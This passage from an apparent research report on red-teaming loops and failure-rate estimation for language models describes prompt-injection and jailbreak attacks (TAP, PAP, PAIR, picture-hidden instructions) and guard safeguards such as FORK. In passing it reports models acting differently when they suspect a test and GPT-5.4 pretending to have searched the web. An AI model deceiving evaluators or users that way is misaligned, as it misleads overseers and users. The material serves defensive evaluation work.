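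The study also can't show what caused the change, because Franco tested finished models from the outside and Anthropic may have altered much more than their safety training. One possibility is that Anthropic was trying to reduce over-blocking, since Fable 5.1 answered far more of the prompts.

### Another round, another attacker or another safeguard?

For the invented office assistant, the first round left 20 failures per 100,000 tasks, 12 from pictures and eight from long conversations. Another round with the same text-only attacker would prevent none of them, while a round with an attacker that hides instructions in pictures could prevent up to 12. Suppose the developer instead makes the assistant ask the user before it sends anything to a new address, and that this stops three quarters of harmful actions, whatever their cause. That would prevent 15 failures, even if the developer didn't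 know the picture attack existed.

Real training loops give some support to changing the attacker first. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender against a fixed set of prompt injections, and the injections' success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds. The defender had almost nothing left to learn in the other six rounds. When the attacker evolved as well, its success rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds, because each round brought new weaknesses to correct.

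The number of attempts needed to find a failure also depends on the kind of attack. In Franco's tests on Fable 5, TAP needed about 20 attempts per confirmed failure, PAP about 240, and a set of fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play templates about 2,800. A TAP attempt takes more work, since it can involve many prompts, but a developer who had used only the fixed disguises would have concluded that almost no failures were left. Putting more effort into the same attack was less productive, since over half of TAP's successes against both Fable models came at the first of its three steps.

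A different attacker can also produce better training data. Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their first round with successful PAIR attacks instead of their own attacker's, changing nothing else. PAIR's score then fell by 72% to 87%, but TAP's fell by only 9% and 13% on the two test sets, compared with 46% and 54% with the original attacker. Training on more PAIR attacks would probably have done little to help the defender resist TAP.

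A safeguard outside the model is most useful when failures are varied and each is rare. If each round halves the failure rate, a filter that stops 90% of the remaining failures prevents more of them than three more rounds would, and those rounds would be the most expensive so far. This assumes that the filter doesn't share the model's blind spots. In Google's tests on Gemini, a warning in the prompt was a better defense against TAP in the calendar case than training on attacks was.

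Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, built a more elaborate safeguard. A separate language model, the guard, checks every action an agent proposes against the user's original request, which the attacker can't alter. The guard follows written rules that the researchers developed over four rounds against an adaptive attacker, without retraining any model. When the guard rejects an action, it explains why, so that an agent doing a legitimate task can correct the action, but the rules limit what the explanation reveals to the attacker.

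In one test, an attacker tampered with the messages and documents that reached an agent run by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A scenario counted as broken if any of five attempts caused the intended harm.

| Safeguard | Scenarios broken | Harmless tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 87.3% |
| LlamaGuard, a general filter for harmful content | 65.1% | 86.9% |
| FORK, run on Qwen3-32B | 19.5% | 87.0% |
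| FORK, run on Sonnet 4.5 | 6.3% | 87.5% |

LlamaGuard made almost no difference, probably because a hijacked payment doesn't look like harmful content. FORK did much better because it had the information to recognise when an action didn't match the request. But the version run on Qwen3-32B over-blocked, cutting the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 87.6% to 75.3%. The version run on Sonnet 4.5 left that share unchanged.

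FORK also needs an extra model call for every action or reply, so its cost grows with use, whereas a developer pays for a retraining round once. FORK is likely cheaper for an agent that makes a few thousand payments a month. For a chatbot that answers billions of messages, most of them harmless, another retraining round may cost less, if it still lowers the failure rate.

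## How can one tell convergence from overfitting?

It is hard to judge from inside the loop whether a round has lowered the failure rate. Suppose the attack success rate (ASR), counted by attempts, falls from 40% to 4% in five rounds. At least three explanations fit:

- The defender has improved, and the attacker's methods rarely work on it any more.
- The attacker is stuck. It keeps rewording strategies that the defender has learned to resist, while others would still work.
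- The judge is too lenient. The true success rate is still 20%, but harmful answers now look different from those in the first round, and the judge recognises only a fifth of them.

The same attacker and judge produce all of the loop's figures, so a developer needs evidence from outside it.

### Tests from outside the loop

The most informative test is to train a fresh attacker, like the one proposed for GPT-5.6, against the final defender, and a copy of that attacker against the original model on the same budget. If the fresh attacker often beats the final defender, that suggests overfitting. If only the copy succeeds, the loop has made attacks harder. The loop's own attacker should also get a final round of training, as it did in the Go experiment.

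Human attackers differ in skill, which can distort this comparison. Ziegler and colleagues gave each contractor a randomly chosen classifier each day without revealing which one it was, and kept the total effort on each classifier roughly equal.

A developer can also keep a whole class of attack out of training, such as instructions hidden in pictures. If the ASR for that class falls about as much as it does for the trained classes, the model has learned something general. If it doesn't fall, the repair is narrow, though it may still be worth having. The held-out class has to use a different strategy from the trained ones, since new emails with the same fake notice would test almost nothing. It also stops being a useful test if the developer keeps using it to choose between candidate models, because the loop then starts to fit that class too.

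Static and adaptive attacks are most useful when run on the same tasks and scored by the same judge. If static attacks fail and adaptive ones succeed, as often happened with Gemini 2.5, the model has probably learned, at least in part, to recognise the old attacks. If static attacks do better than adaptive ones, the adaptive attacker is weak. If both fail, the developer still needs the fresh attacker to rule out a shared blind spot.

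None of these tests shows that the mined failures caused the improvement. To test that, the developer needs a control, a second copy of the starting model that gets the same amount of training on ordinary data. If the control improves as much, the mining added nothing. If the model trained on mined failures does better than the control against new attacks and equally well on ordinary inputs, the mining has made it more robust with no visible drawback. But it may do worse on ordinary inputs, as in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment with questions that had fooled BERT.

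To check the judge, people should regrade a random sample of the answers it graded, without seeing its verdicts. The sample has to include both answers the judge passed and answers it flagged. In the example of the lenient judge, 16 of every 96 answers it passed are really failures, so regrading 100 passed answers should turn up about 17 failures.

The developer also has to test for over-blocking with harmless requests that resemble attacks. If the model refuses more of these as the attack success rate falls, it may only have become more cautious. OpenAI reports both measures for GPT-6 Astra, which handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing harmless ones more often.

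### Counting failures that hardly ever happen

The deployment failure rate has to be measured on a random sample of ordinary tasks, and a small sample provides little information about rare failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the rate could still be 0.3%, and confirming a target of one failure in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure. The trials also have to be independent, so 10,000 rewordings of 20 emails provide much less evidence than 10,000 separate emails.

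Redwood's final injury filter missed two of 2,447 injurious snippets, or 0.08%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 0.3%. The interval for the version that missed three is about 0.03% to 0.36%, so this test could not have detected even a halving of the miss rate.

Comparing two models takes more data still. To distinguish failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed in each arm is approximately

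*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 7.85.
- The sum in square brackets is 0.000999 + 0.0004998, or about 0.0015.
- The squared difference is 0.0005² = 0.00000025.

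This gives 7.85 × 0.0015 / 0.00000025, or about 47,000 trials in each arm, with about 47 failures expected in one arm and 24 in the other. For Redwood's filter, each trial is an injurious snippet. Only 2.4% of random snippets were injurious, so finding 47,000 would require labelling about 1.9 million random snippets.

For the invented office assistant, distinguishing a rate of 30 failures per 100,000 tasks from a rate of 20 takes about 390,000 tasks per version if each version runs on different tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks can require far fewer tasks, because only those where one version fails and the other succeeds affect the comparison. If retraining repaired some failures and caused no new ones, six such tasks would be enough for a statistically significant difference, and about 80,000 shared tasks would give an 80% chance of finding at least six.

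### Failures found by search are not a rate

A search finds failures much faster than random sampling does. However, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often that failure occurs. Because the search favours difficult cases, its failure count needs a correction before it can replace one from random sampling.

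Importance sampling can estimate how often a model fails in use. The developer deliberately oversamples cases where failures are likely, then weights each failure by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of case *x* in use and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test. For example, if 1% of an assistant's tasks involve a forwarded email but half of the developer's 1,000 tests do, each failure on an email test gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

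| Type of task | Share in use | Share in test | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a forwarded email | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Without one | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 51 | 2.98 |

The raw failure rate is 5.1%, while the corrected estimate is 2.98/1,000, or about 0.3%. The single failure without a forwarded email counts for almost twice as much as the other 50 together. Without that failure, the estimate would have been 0.1%. Importance sampling becomes unreliable in this way when the test rarely samples cases that are common in use and can fail. If the test never samples them, *q*(*x*) = 0 and no weight can correct the estimate.

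A red team usually can't apply this correction because it doesn't know *p*(*x*). Its attacker may be able to calculate its chance of writing a certain email, but nobody knows the chance that a customer will receive that email. Researchers have therefore mostly studied cases where they can calculate both probabilities.

### Rates too low to observe

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small language model would choose a particular word fragment as its next output, given random inputs from distributions they had defined. They ran the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was allowed only 65,536 runs of the model.

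Importance sampling did best, but it relied on a search for inputs that produced the rare output. If such inputs are too hard to find, the estimate is likely to be zero, so the method can miss the same failures as the mining loop. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating into its tail, which was less accurate but didn't require finding any failures.

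Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test and confirmed that the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest outputs. The best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of likelier steps. For example, six steps with a 10% chance each make up a one-in-a-million event. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered. When the scoring penalised underestimates heavily, the method that overestimated scored best, so the best choice depends on how much harm a missed danger would do.

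Failures can also be rare because a chatbot's answers to the same request vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

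To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Both probabilities can be calculated because each model assigns a probability to every answer. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It requires access to the model's weights and depends on an automated judge. The comparison with ordinary sampling left out requests for which 10,000 samples had produced no harmful answer, so it doesn't verify the lowest estimates.

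Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of even rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce the event, then weighting its outputs. They tested the method on over 300 events with independently established probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2 Small, 128 samples per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, so most estimates were within a factor of about 16. A developer could use such an estimate to decide whether a risk is closer to one in a million or one in a billion, but not whether a round has halved it. Training can also make the copy favor a few easy ways of producing the event over others, much like an attacker in mode collapse. The largest models tested had about 2.6 billion parameters.

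### Forecasting from a small sample

All of these methods estimate one probability at a time, but a deployed model receives many different requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a few hundred requests to predict how likely the riskiest request among tens of thousands would be to produce a harmful behaviour. They estimated this chance for each request in the small set and extrapolated from the ten highest. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the riskiest request's expected chance of producing the behaviour. Suppose *p* is one in 10,000 among 100 requests and one in 1,000 among 1,000. With base-10 logarithms, −log *p*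 drops from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 1.69, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, so they missed other wordings of the same information.

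### Replaying real conversations

A developer with a released product can sample from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Since the sample is representative, the share of bad replies estimates the rate of misbehaviour in deployment without weighting. They tested the method on four models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations.

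They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, so it resembles a collection of mined failures. Some kinds of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes, while the standard test predicted seven. Three of the test's six misses were ties, in which neither model failed on any prompt. In another, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 2.1% to 2.9% on the test between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in actual use they fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 replies, the rate the simulation had predicted.

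Its forecasts of the rates themselves were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which ruled out changes in users as the cause. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecast was no better than assuming the rates would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

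The researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour would have to be for them to notice it. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch anything that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds with a 5% overall chance of missing one. The threshold *θ* is then the rate at which

Pr[Binomial(*N*, *θ*) < 10] = 0.05/10.

With *N* ≈ 700,000 replies, *θ* is 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases. *θ* is nearly seven times the 3/*N* bound because a single case isn't enough to identify a new pattern in the audit. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

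Replayed conversations are also harder to recognize as tests, which matters because models may behave differently when they suspect one. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because an unreleased agent can't be allowed to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast based on simulating the company's internal coding traffic. OpenAI notes that the method could predict any property of a deployed model, which would include how often it refuses harmless requests.

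### When users or attackers change

All these estimates depend on a distribution of requests that can shift after release. Jones and colleagues assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. Even innocent rewording can change the risk. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase one harmful question 25 times, and the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would answer it harmfully rose from about one in 10 million to 28% for the riskiest version. Williams and colleagues' method uses conversations from users of the previous model, and they warn that new tools or new uses could produce failures that old conversations don't trigger.

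Attackers are a harder problem, since they look for whatever the new model gets wrong. Shi and colleagues use the example of a battery, where safety concerns how often it fails in normal use and security concerns how easily someone can make it fail. Replaying last month's traffic can measure a model's safety in this sense, but measuring its security requires an adaptive attacker and a measure of effort, such as the time or compute per successful attack. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't measure security either, because it describes only the attacker that produced the sample.

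Developers can repeat their forecasts with new traffic after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among incoming requests, which could give a warning before the first failure.

### Signals and checks

| Signal | What it suggests | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's ASR falls | A better defender, a stuck attacker or a lenient judge | Train a fresh attacker against the final model and have people grade the answers |
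| The fresh attacker fails | A robust defender or a weak attacker | Train a copy of it against the original model |
| Stored attacks fail but adaptive ones succeed | The model recognises old attacks | Test harmless text that shares their wording or position |
| Trained attack classes improve but a held-out class doesn't | A narrow repair | Compare several held-out classes, before and after training |
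| Attacks from early rounds work again | Forgetting | Replay every round's attacks against every saved version |
| The control arm improves just as much | The gain came from extra training, not mining | Repeat both arms with a larger test set |
| ASR falls while refusals rise | More caution, not better judgement | Score harmless requests that resemble attacks |
| The judge passes almost every answer | A safe model or a lenient judge | Have people regrade a random sample of passed answers |
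| A random sample contains no failures | A low failure rate or too small a sample | Compare 3/*n* with the target rate |
| The rate after release differs from the forecast | A change in users or attackers, or an unrealistic simulation | Have the released model replay its own recent conversations |
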